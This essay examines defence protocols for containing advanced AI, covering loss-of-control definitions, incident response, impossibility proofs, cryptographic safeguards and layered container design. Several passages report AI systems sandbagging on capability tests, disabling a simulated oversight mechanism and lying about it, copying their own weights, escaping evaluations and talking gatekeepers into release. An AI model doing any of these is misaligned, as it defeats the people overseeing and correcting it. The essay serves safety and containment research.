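# Defence protocols against an AI that may be too powerful to contain, and whether they are worth building

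## What a defence protocol is, and why it might fail

A defence protocol is a set of measures, prepared in advance, for containing an artificial intelligence (AI) system, stopping it if it escapes, and limiting the harm. The measures range from everyday ones, such as a test computer with no internet connection, to drastic ones, such as a plan for cutting the power to a country's data centres. AI companies already use some of these measures, but others have been proposed and not yet put into practice.

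People are interested in defence protocols because AI systems may become more capable than the people guarding them. That possibility also leads to the main objection, which is that a system clever enough to need containing may also be clever enough to get past the defences. Some people conclude that the effort is wasted, while others accept that the defences might fail and want to build them anyway.

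### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) described it as a hypothetical agent, and it is still hypothetical. A defence protocol could be useful before one exists, because a system well short of superintelligence could do serious damage with the right skills and access, and many of the same measures would apply to it.

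The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "loss of control" to mean that nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and that regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". This excludes ordinary misbehaviour. For example, an early version of one chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and hack them. Nobody had intended this, but people still had control of the chatbot.

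Definitions of loss of control differ. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts control as lost when there is no clear path to regaining it, and includes cases where people cede control passively. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety lab Apollo Research, draws twelve concrete scenarios from 130 works and proposes a spectrum instead of a definition. The mildest cases are "deviations", which cause some harm or inconvenience. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is human extinction. A defence protocol is most useful for bounded loss of control, because small deviations need little preparation and extinction leaves nobody to respond.

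A rogue AI acts outside human control and against what its developers and users intend. It need not be malicious. Researchers once trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal nobody meant to give it. A far more capable system that acquired a goal by a similar accident might resist shutdown because shutdown would interfere with that goal. People could also deliberately build or instruct a system to undermine control. Control can also be lost without a rogue AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) includes accidents in which many AI systems interact too fast for anyone to intervene, much as trading programs can crash a market in minutes.

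Containment means restricting what a system can reach or affect, but writers apply the word to two different tasks. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) uses it to mean preventing an AI from tampering with its surroundings during testing, and keeping the test results trustworthy. Gruetzemacher uses it to mean stopping an incident that is already under way. Someone could be fairly hopeful about containing a system in a laboratory but have almost no hope of containing it once it is on the open internet.

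### The stages of a protocol

Gruetzemacher's outline follows the routine that computer security teams use for break-ins: detect the problem, verify it, contain it, remove it, and recover. A full protocol also needs safeguards before any escape, and preparation long before that.

A defence protocol starts with the container, the environment in which the system runs. A developer might test a new model inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one) that has no internet connection. Babcock and colleagues also wanted logs that the system cannot alter, a way to restore the hardware to a clean state after each test, and several overlapping barriers, so that a flaw in one does not undo the rest. Security engineers call this layering defence in depth.

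Detection means noticing that something has gone wrong. A tripwire inside the container halts the program and alerts the developers if the system touches a part of the computer that it has no reason to use. Finding a system that has already escaped is harder. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using watermarks and AI-text detectors to help locate a rogue AI. Someone must then decide whether the alarm is real and whether it amounts to an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for that decision.

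The simplest example of containment after an escape is shutting down the data centre where the rogue system is running. If the system has spread further, authorities might have to cut network links across whole regions. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced system would need to function at global scale: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. For accidents, he recommends cutting these off with a circuit breaker, a pre-set automatic cut-off meant for a quick reset, like the one that halts trading on a stock exchange when prices fall steeply. Against an adversary, he recommends escalatory measures, which somebody in authority orders and keeps in force until the threat is verifiably gone.

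Neutralisation means permanently removing a contained system before lifting the restrictions. Engineers could restart the affected data centres in a limited diagnostic mode, search for remaining copies, and reconnect only cleared machines. Without this step, a copy that had stayed dormant through the shutdown could resume running once the network came back, and the responders would have to contain it again despite the disruption they had already caused.

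Recovery means repairing the damage, much of which may come from the response itself. After days without networks, for instance, someone has to restart deliveries of food and medicine.

Resilience is the ability of infrastructure and institutions to withstand both an attack and the measures used to stop it. A rogue system would have more difficulty keeping control of a power station with a manual shutdown that no software can override. A network outage would be less deadly if the food supply could survive it. Gruetzemacher argues for secure food supplies partly because officials are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable.

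### Why such a system might be hard to stop

Babcock and colleagues argued in 2016 that a system which understands its situation can plan around an off switch, though some commentators took comfort from having one. The system might hide its abilities during testing, or behave well until it had somewhere else to run.

Researchers have observed parts of this in laboratories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that regularly recognise test prompts as tests, and models that scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. In another experiment, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. The set-ups were contrived and the researchers caught the behaviour, but the results are still a difficulty for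 any protocol that depends on knowing beforehand how capable a system is.

A defence protocol might also fail because the AI copies itself. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a system that could put its weights on other machines would survive the loss of the first one. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, raises the possibility of a superintelligence that spreads copies of itself across the internet and makes hiding its presence a top priority. In at least one laboratory study, a model that had the chance copied what researchers had presented to it as its own weights to a new server. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, assessed that models could not reliably complete key steps of replication, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers, and could not operate alone for long enough to cause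 a loss of control. It has since become harder to be confident of this, because in the summer of 2026 AI agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) starts from these incidents.

Speed also favours the system. Gruetzemacher warns that some incidents could unfold faster than people make decisions. Automatic cut-offs would avoid the delay of human decisions, but a false alarm could trigger one that blacks out a country. He therefore requires human authorisation for most of the drastic measures, which brings back the delay.

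A defence protocol may also fail if it relies on a gatekeeper, a person whose consent a contained system needs before it gets more access, because that person may be open to persuasion. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky once played a boxed AI and talked people playing the gatekeeper into letting him out, even though they had a financial incentive to refuse. Others later replicated the result. A few games between people are poor evidence of how often a trained gatekeeper would give in to a machine, but they show that talk alone can persuade a gatekeeper to release a contained system.

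A society can make an AI hard to stop by relying on it, even if the AI does nothing clever. If an AI helps to run power grids, communications or finance, switching it off may do damage that no government wants to be responsible for.

Opinion has swung on whether any of this is manageable. The early proposals were for a "box", an isolated computer with very narrow outputs. Yampolskiy, for example, proposed letting the AI answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions, which would leave it little room for persuasion but also make it much less useful. Babcock and colleagues argued for cheaper, imperfect containers that developers might adopt. Pessimism still spread, and Gruetzemacher blames it for how little anyone wrote about handling an escape, which people assumed would be unmanageable. Interest revived in 2025. That February, China's new national emergency plan listed AI security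 incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, which *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes as a sign of official concern about catastrophe. In October, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reported on four runs of an exercise in which players, acting as the senior members of the US National Security Council, had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A year later, after the summer's escapes, Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* named Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies reportedly drawing up contingency plans and running scenarios of a runaway AI.

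### Three cases and three claims

Part of the disagreement comes from people picturing different systems. In the weak case, ordinary safeguards would be enough, because somebody would notice the problem and turn the system off. In the intermediate case, ordinary safeguards would fail, but defences prepared for the purpose would work. In the overwhelming case, nothing would stop the system. The intermediate case is the only one in which a defence protocol determines whether the system is stopped. A protocol is unnecessary against a weak system and can at best delay an overwhelming one.

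The value of a protocol is roughly the probability of the intermediate case multiplied by the harm the protocol would avert in it, and this has to exceed what the protocol costs. If one person puts that probability at one in ten and another at one in ten thousand, they will differ a thousandfold on the protocol's value, even if they agree on everything else, including that a true superintelligence would win.

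Nobody has a good way of measuring that probability. For a system to cause a loss of control, it must have the ability to do so and a tendency to use its abilities that way, and people must have deployed it somewhere it can do harm. Experts disagree about all three conditions. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) found only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios, but concluded that even this justified continued monitoring.

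The boundaries between these cases can also shift. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) allows that even world-class containment may fail against some superintelligences, which leaves open the possibility that it would hold others. Better defences widen the range of systems that could be contained. Gruetzemacher wants resilience measures to rest on physical and mathematical limits, which a system cannot get round by being clever. Such measures could make an otherwise irreversible escape reversible, though still very hard to reverse. Delay makes containment harder. A system that has just escaped may still depend on a few machines that people can find, but Somani and colleagues caution that containment may be ineffective once a system has gained significant control over resources. People might therefore be able to stop a system on its first day out but not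 a month later.

People are also confused about what the pessimists are claiming. They go from saying that containment cannot be guaranteed to saying that it will fail, and then that it is not worth building, though neither conclusion follows from the claim before it.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue from the theory of computation that strict containment of a superintelligence is infeasible. Even if they are right that containment cannot be guaranteed, it does not follow that a particular defence will fail. No bank vault is guaranteed to stop every possible burglar, yet most vaults are never robbed. Predicting failure requires some knowledge of the particular system and the defences around it.

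Expecting a defence protocol to fail doesn't settle whether to build it, either. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) is among the most pessimistic papers on stopping an AI that has already spread around the world. Vermeer judged the existing technical tools unlikely to be reliable, but he also called planning before a crisis essential and put prevention above everything else. These views are consistent, because defences that would probably fail against an AI that has already spread may still help to catch it earlier, and because the alternative to a poor plan may be improvisation.

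Someone could also consistently expect containment to work fairly well and still oppose spending much on it, because it makes AI less useful, because the money would do more good in research on making systems safe in the first place, or because developers who feel protected may take bigger risks. These objections concern the drawbacks of containment, and no theorem about superintelligence bears on them.

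Believing that containment will fail can also help make it fail. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* lists developers' belief that containment would not work as one reason a project might build a superintelligence without any containment.

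## What theory says about containing a superior intelligence

People who believe that containment must fail often cite a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no computer program can correctly sort every other program into harmful and harmless. The dispute is about how much this proof implies for a particular AI in a particular container. Researchers at RAND have since looked for mathematical and physical limits that would hold back the AI itself.

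### The proof that containment is incomputable

The proof builds on Alan Turing's result, published in the 1930s, that the halting problem cannot be solved. The problem is to find a single method that always determines correctly, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. A program that counts to ten will stop, but one that counts until it reaches the largest whole number will run for ever, because there is no largest whole number.

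His argument works by contradiction. It assumes that someone has written Halts(P, I), a program that always answers correctly whether program P stops when given input I. Someone else could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program P and uses Halts to check whether P would stop if given its own text. Contrary then does the opposite, looping for ever if Halts answers that P stops and stopping if Halts answers that P loops. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the reverse of whatever Halts predicts. Halts is therefore wrong about at least one program, which contradicts the assumption that it is always correct. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem "undecidable" if no program can answer every instance of it correctly.

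Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. They define two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm, blocks the program if the result is TRUE, and lets it run if the result is FALSE. Because Control cannot work without Harm, their proof concerns whether Harm can be computed.

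Take any program T and any input I, and build a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), with two instructions:

1. Run T on input I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time to do it.

T runs in isolation, so the first instruction hurts nobody. The computer reaches the second instruction only if the first one finishes. HaltHarm therefore harms people in exactly those cases where T halts:

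Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T halts on I.

Anyone with a perfect Harm function could solve the halting problem. To find out whether T halts on input I, they would wrap T in HaltHarm, use Harm to check the resulting program without running it, and read off the answer. Turing proved that no method can decide this for every T and I, so a perfect Harm function can't exist.

This covers arbitrary programs. To extend it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any program on any input, and that at least one of the operations available to it harms people. Judging the machine then means judging every program it might run, so they conclude that containment is incomputable.

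The same obstacle applies to properties other than harm. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general test exists for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that superintelligence is such a property, so people might not know when a superintelligence had arrived.

The impossibility proof depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment, as a strategy that stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm *and allows it to act otherwise*. Switching the computer off prevents harm without any need for prediction, but it fails this definition because it also prevents harmless actions. The theorem rules out a strategy that stops every harmful action without ever stopping a harmless one, and it has no bearing on how strong a box is.

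In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues called containment impossible in principle, but in the 2021 journal version they narrowed the claim to "total containment". They wrote there that, at best, the error rate in practice can be arbitrarily small but never zero. People accept small error rates in bridges and vaccines, but they disagree about whether one is achievable in containing an AI, or tolerable when a single error might leave no chance to recover.

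### Judging one program at a time

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, argues that people need to judge only the program they are about to run, not every possible program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no general procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, and engineers have proved much larger programs correct, including an operating system.

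Recent mathematical work on the busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues had used to show how hard even tiny programs can be to analyse, illustrates this well. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. Its number of "states" measures the size of the table. The busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols, or in another version runs for the most steps, among all machines of a given size that eventually halt. Finding it means working out which machines halt. In 2021 the five-state busy beaver was still unconfirmed, because around 40 machines seemed to run for ever but nobody had proved that they did. One researcher had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever settle the five-state case.

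*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. The longest-running machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. Since a universal method is impossible, the group wrote partial methods, each of which handles a large family of machines. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs because none of these methods worked on them. A computer has checked the entire proof. The halting problem is undecidable in general, but the group has decided every case of this size.

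The same can happen with much harder cases. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state machine that would halt only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, were false. For years nobody could say whether it would halt. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's AI, Claude, so the machine runs for ever. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

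But the busy beaver work should also worry anyone who hopes to verify an AI. One of the thirteen difficult machines has only five states, yet it needed a computer-checked proof of almost 7,000 lines. Another falls into an infinite loop only after more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps of apparently chaotic behaviour, so nobody could have found the loop by watching it run. Some six-state machines look impossible to decide with current mathematics, and the standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, cannot settle the behaviour of a particular 748-state machine. Alfonseca and colleagues had already noted that the method for deciding busy beavers must grow more complex without bound as the machines grow. A modern AI model has billions of parameters, which were set by training and not arranged to make checking easy.

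A checker can deal with the hard cases by blocking them. Suppose it spends up to an hour searching for a proof that a program is harmless, allows the program if it finds one, and blocks it otherwise. It always gives an answer within the hour, and it never releases a harmful program if its definition of harm and its rules of proof are sound. This doesn't contradict Turing's result, because the checker doesn't have to recognise every harmless program. Given HaltHarm(T, I), it would block the program unless it could prove that T runs for ever on input I.

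Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI model after the fact, so they propose that developers build models from parts with proven properties. An ordinary neural network suits this approach because it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications for each input and so always halts. A second program, the judge, then inspects the network's output. If the judge rejects it, the system substitutes a dummy output known to pass. The combined system can therefore never emit anything the judge would reject, whatever happens inside the network.

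That guarantee covers one output at a time, but AI agents work in loops. An agent calls its model, acts on the answer and calls the model again with the result, perhaps thousands of times. As Melo and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that runs a model in a loop may never halt, even if the model always does. Their remedy is a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. Although it is undecidable in general whether a program will ever halt, one can find out whether it halts within a million steps by running it for that many. A judge that approves each step might also miss a harmful plan whose steps are harmless on their own.

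The theorem also does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A computer with M bits of memory can be in at most 2<sup>M</sup> different states. Without outside input, it must either halt or repeat a state within 2<sup>M</sup> steps, and if it repeats a state it will loop forever. The halting problem is therefore decidable for every computer ever built, but solving it this way is impossible in practice. Even one megabit of memory, a tiny amount by modern standards, gives about 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> states, and Melo and colleagues note that the checking computer would have to be much larger than the one it checks.

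Proving that an AI is safe also requires someone to define "harm" precisely enough for a program to test it, which Melo and colleagues call the main difficulty in practice. We could realistically prove that an AI never writes to a certain part of a disk, but not that its advice on monetary policy will never hurt anyone, and no amount of progress on the halting problem would change that.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply about particular programs. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of software, such as train scheduling systems, but argue that such restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence. In their view, the problems people would want it to solve, such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, require a machine that can run any program and take in the whole state of the world. CSER replies that an AI could be very capable without running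 arbitrary programs, and that running them indiscriminately would not be very intelligent. I find CSER's logic convincing, though current practice supports Alfonseca and colleagues. Developers already let AI agents write and run their own code, because that is a large part of what makes them useful.

### The wider case against control

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any method, including containment. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, yet he found no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that anyone could control a superintelligence. He focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to it would also cover easier cases. He concludes that people can at best make "safer AI", which he considers not safe enough when human extinction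 is at stake. He considers containers, off switches and tripwires temporary measures at best.

Yampolskiy has a good point about temporary measures, since a container that holds this year's model may not hold next year's. His burden-of-proof argument is weaker, because the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that it is impossible. Nobody had a proof that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people flew. Yampolskiy himself quotes Yudkowsky, who says "impossible" can mean either that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that." Much of the case for uncontrollability still rests on the second meaning.

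Choosing the worst case also leaves out the systems for which a defence protocol matters most. Yampolskiy accepts that some kinds of control may work in some situations, and that people can completely verify some programs, such as one that plays noughts and crosses. Nearly every system that anyone will have to contain in the next few years lies between that program and a self-improving superintelligence. His claim that partial safety doesn't exist where extinction is possible is also hard to accept, because a safeguard that cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 5% would be extremely valuable even though it was only partly effective.

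*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, published in 2026, combines the halting problem with Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Even if that is right, unpredictable behaviour is compatible with containment. For example, a lottery machine holds its balls until someone opens it, even though nobody can predict which ball it will release.

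The philosopher David Chalmers raised a different problem in *The Singularity*. He considered running an AI inside a simulated world from which no information could leak out, and concluded that a leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless. If nothing comes out, people learn nothing from the AI and might as well not have built it. Once they can observe it, information is coming out, and the AI may be able to influence whoever is watching.

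A proposal on the forum LessWrong, *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, shows how hard it is to check whether containment works. A reader asked how anyone would know whether the box worked if it let no output through. The reply was that any holes in the box would soon be obvious, because the superintelligence would change the world dramatically and probably make Earth uninhabitable.

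Chalmers's dilemma holds for perfect isolation, but most proposals, such as Yampolskiy's multiple-choice box, let some information out and try to limit the damage it can do. Even a single yes or no can tell us whether a proof contains an error.

### Limits that also bind the AI

Neither a superintelligence nor the people guarding it can solve the halting problem. Vermeer and Heitzenrater build on this kind of observation in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a 2025 RAND report. They propose, as a hypothesis still to be tested, that reliable safeguards against a superintelligence are feasible, although Vermeer had been pessimistic about stopping an AI that has already spread around the world. They draw on 2025 work by their RAND colleagues Geist and Moon on limits that no intelligence can overcome, and they look for such limits in computation, information theory and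 the manipulation of the physical world.

Like security engineers defending against human attackers, they want safeguards that stop the AI from achieving its goal or, failing that, slow it down and expose it, and they don't expect a perfect defence. They borrow four concepts from security engineering.

A primitive is a building block that rests on mathematics or physics, such as a cipher or a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. A protocol sets out how primitives work together, such as how two people agree on a key before exchanging messages. Practices are the habits and rules that keep a protocol usable by people, such as who may open the safe where the keys are. A threat model is an exact description of what the attacker can do. "Secure" means nothing without one, because a bicycle lock may be secure against a passer-by but useless against someone with an angle grinder. People who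 treat superintelligence as a threat model have to say which abilities worry them instead of assuming that it can do anything.

In the main example, two people, Alice and Bob, want to exchange a message without an AI named AIvan reading it. AIvan becomes more capable as the example goes on. At first it can discover keys stored on a connected computer, so Alice and Bob move their keys offline. They add Faraday shielding, which blocks electromagnetic signals, in case AIvan can pick up emissions from their equipment. If AIvan has a quantum computer, they switch to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist such machines. Finally, if AIvan can invent new physics, they use a one-time pad, a cipher whose secrecy doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is.

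### Why a one-time pad is different

A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message. Suppose Alice wants to send HOLD. She numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds a random key letter to each letter of the message, and subtracts 26 from any total above 25. With the key QXBM, HOLD becomes XLMP. Bob has the same key and subtracts it to recover HOLD.

AIvan intercepts XLMP and tries all 26<sup>4</sup>, or 456,976, possible keys, which a computer can do quickly. The key QXBM gives HOLD, but SUIL gives FREE and FHZM gives SEND. Every four-letter string appears exactly once among the results, and all the keys were equally likely, so AIvan cannot tell which one Alice used.

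The general proof is hardly longer. Let M be the message, K the key and C = M + K the encrypted text, with n letters each. For any message m and any encrypted text c, exactly one key turns m into c, and Alice picked that key with probability 1/26<sup>n</sup>. The probability of seeing c is therefore the same whatever the message was, and by Bayes' rule

P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m).

AIvan learns nothing about the content by intercepting the message. More computing power or intelligence doesn't help, because the information isn't there. If AIvan thought beforehand that HOLD was 70% likely, it should still think so.

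The proof holds only if the key is truly random, at least as long as the message, known only to Alice and Bob, and never reused. If Alice encrypts two messages with the same key, AIvan can subtract one encrypted text from the other. The key cancels out, leaving the difference between the two messages, which may be enough to reconstruct both if they are in ordinary language. The Soviet Union broke the condition against reuse in the Second World War by issuing duplicate pad pages, which allowed American codebreakers to read some of the traffic.

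*The Power of Intelligence* argues that atomic-scale uncertainty can grow until large-scale motion is unpredictable, however intelligent the predictor. A device that generates keys from physical noise can use this unpredictability, provided nobody has tampered with the device.

A pad hides a message's contents, but not its length or the fact that Alice sent it. It also doesn't stop AIvan from altering the encrypted text in transit, which matters if the message is an order to shut down a data centre. Alice and Bob can guard against that by using some extra key to compute a check value. A 128-bit check can limit the chance of a successful forgery to about one in 10<sup>38</sup> per attempt, regardless of the forger's intelligence. Neither the pad nor the check value helps if AIvan is already inside Alice's computer, reading the message before she encrypts it, or if it persuades Bob to hand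 over the key.

The main burden is delivering the keys, since somebody has to carry them to Bob in advance. That makes pads impractical for most internet traffic but practical for a few vital messages. A one-terabyte drive of random data would cover a billion orders of a thousand characters each. A government could reasonably use pads for emergency orders during an AI incident, though they would not help contain the AI.

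### Public-key encryption and the lattice results

Most encryption on the internet cannot use pads, because a browser and a shop's website have no secret key shared in advance. Public-key encryption solves this by letting Bob publish a key that anyone can use to encrypt a message to him, while he keeps a matching private key that decrypts it. In the best-known version, RSA, the private key depends on two large prime numbers and the public key contains their product. Multiplying the primes is easy, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a practical amount of time.

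The published key, however, contains all the information needed to work out the private one. An attacker with unlimited time could always do so, so the protection depends entirely on how long this takes. Cryptographers believe that no fast method exists because many clever people have searched for one and failed, but nobody has proved it. Their failure is weaker evidence when the attacker may be cleverer than all of them.

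The assumption has already changed once. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly, and cryptographers began looking for problems that would resist quantum computers too. Many settled on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where finding the point closest to a given position seems very hard. The US standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, rely on lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes the schemes more efficient.

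On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results on lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had found. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) that one paper describes a new attack, while the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The proofs are machine-checked. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. For n = 1,024, an algorithm that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps, which is exponential, needs 2<sup>1,024</sup> steps. One that takes n<sup>log n</sup> steps, which is quasi-polynomial, needs 2<sup>100</sup> (taking the logarithm to base 2), which is still far too many to carry out. These figures are illustrative and don't describe the actual attack.

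The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, November 2026). The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption. The US standards agency NIST said on 3 December 2026 it remained confident in its standards (*Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*).

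So the post-quantum layer that Alice and Bob relied on remains unbroken, but it is less certain how long it will last. The episode is partly reassuring, because the same AI model produced evidence for the security of other lattice systems and experts assessed the attack within days. But they could do that because Anthropic published it. A rogue AI that found a better algorithm would have good reason to keep it secret, and the defenders might go on trusting a broken cipher. The attack doesn't affect the one-time pad, because no algorithm can recover information that the encrypted text doesn't contain.

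A more general worry applies to safeguards that rest on computational difficulty. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that complexity theory mostly concerns methods that solve every instance of a problem, while an AI needs to solve only the instance in front of it. CSER replied to Alfonseca and colleagues that an undecidable problem can have easy cases. The same reasoning works against defenders here, because a hard problem can have easy cases too. Cryptographers therefore choose keys at random from problems whose typical cases they believe to be hard. For some lattice problems they can prove that typical cases are as hard as the worst cases of a related problem, but the difficulty of those worst cases is itself an assumption.

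These limits would not make an AI weak in general, either. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that an AI could use more resources or settle for approximate answers, and that a small advantage in intelligence can produce disproportionately better results. A chess program, for example, can beat every living player without solving chess. The limits are useful where a defender can force the AI to solve the hard problem, but those situations are fairly rare.

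### Objections to the RAND hypothesis

Human attackers have already beaten several of the safeguards that Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend, so it seems odd to expect those safeguards to work against something far more capable. The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site even though an air gap physically separated the control systems from the internet. Shielding and encryption fail if somebody deceives or bribes the person in charge of them. Limiting an AI to a narrow channel may not help much if a short message is enough to do harm.

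In most of these cases the attackers bypassed the mathematics or physics and exploited the people or the surrounding equipment. That shows defenders where to spend their effort, but it is only a partial answer, because an AI would attack the whole system and not just its strongest part. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and that each attempt risks detection, particularly if several people must consent. Stuxnet also required extensive preparation for a single target, and researchers eventually found it. Its example fits their modest aim of making attacks difficult and visible better than it fits the idea that air gaps are worthless.

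Defences may also adapt too slowly. Engineers have to re-evaluate safeguards thoroughly and repeatedly as the threat changes, which can take years, and an AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months. The lattice assessments show that experts can judge one new attack quickly, but replacing a cipher across the world's computers takes much longer. Defenders could reduce the problem by using one-time pads and physical separation for the most important systems now, since the proof behind a pad won't need revising when a better model comes out. They would still have to keep checking the people and equipment that handle the pads. I don't see a good reply to this objection if AI progress is very fast.

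The hardest objection is that an AI would have many possible targets and might need only one. It could turn weapons, water supplies, power stations, food production and self-driving cars against people. It might also invent a weapon that no existing safeguard addresses, and encryption would not help against that. That possibility belongs to the overwhelming case, and the RAND hypothesis offers little against it.

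Suppose an AI attacks 1,000 known targets, and each attack has a 0.1% chance of success. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 63%. Defenders can lower that chance by adding layers of protection. Three independent layers that each fail 10% of the time give the 0.1% in this example, and two more such layers for every target would bring the overall chance down to about 1%. Defenders could also concentrate on the few targets where a single success would be catastrophic. But the benefit of extra layers depends heavily on their failing independently, and an AI that can talk its way past one guard can probably talk its way past the next.

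## Designs for containing a system where it runs

Extra layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons, so a container for an AI combines several kinds of safeguard. A full design isolates the system from networks, limits what it can communicate, and adds tripwires, independent monitoring, a way to halt it, and rules about who has access. For years such designs were mostly theoretical. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI rebuilt the environment in which it trains its models along similar lines and published part of the design.

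### What each layer is for

Testing an unfamiliar AI can be dangerous, even though tests are needed to show whether it is safe to test. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues imagined a very capable AI learning to play Super Mario Brothers, with a high score as its only goal. Human players have found glitches in the game that let them skip levels. The AI would treat such glitches as ordinary moves, like running and jumping, and it would treat a flaw in the computer running the game the same way if using it raised the score. It could therefore leave its test environment without any hostility to people.

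The most obvious layer is an air gap, which keeps a system off the internet. It doesn't stop the system from falsifying its test results, interfering with the monitors or altering the hardware so that something survives the test. Staff may also break the air gap by connecting a machine to get round a technical problem. Babcock and colleagues also wanted tests isolated from one another, so that systems running side by side could not share information.

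Limits on communication deal with a system's intended output, which can influence its readers or carry hidden content. Babcock and colleagues suggested that above some level of intelligence an untrusted AI should have no two-way conversations, and that above a still higher level people should handle even its log files with great care. These limits are awkward to apply because developers need to know how intelligent the system is to choose the right ones, and they are testing it partly to find that out.

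A tripwire, which reacts to one specific event, works only if the system can neither remove it nor learn in detail where it is.

Monitoring is broader, since a monitor follows everything the system does and checks whether it looks wrong. It should run independently, on equipment that the contained system cannot reach. Babcock and colleagues preferred to put detection in the outer layers, so that staff would notice an AI breaking through an inner layer before it could start on the next one. They also wanted developers to be able to repeat every test with the same inputs and random numbers, so they could replay a suspicious episode and study it.

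The mechanism for halting the system has to work whether or not the system cooperates, and ideally even when other equipment is failing. Rules for human access determine who may talk to the system, who may change its settings, and who may approve loosening any of the other layers of containment.

### A tool for testing

Nobody involved in this early work expected a container to hold a superintelligence for ever. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, agreed with the sceptics that containment is not a long-term solution. They wanted it as a safe place to test for more durable properties, such as whether an AI had learned what people value. Another was corrigibility, meaning the AI helps its creators find and fix its faults, or at least doesn't resist them. An AI with both properties would not need a container, but developers were very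 unlikely to produce one at the first attempt.

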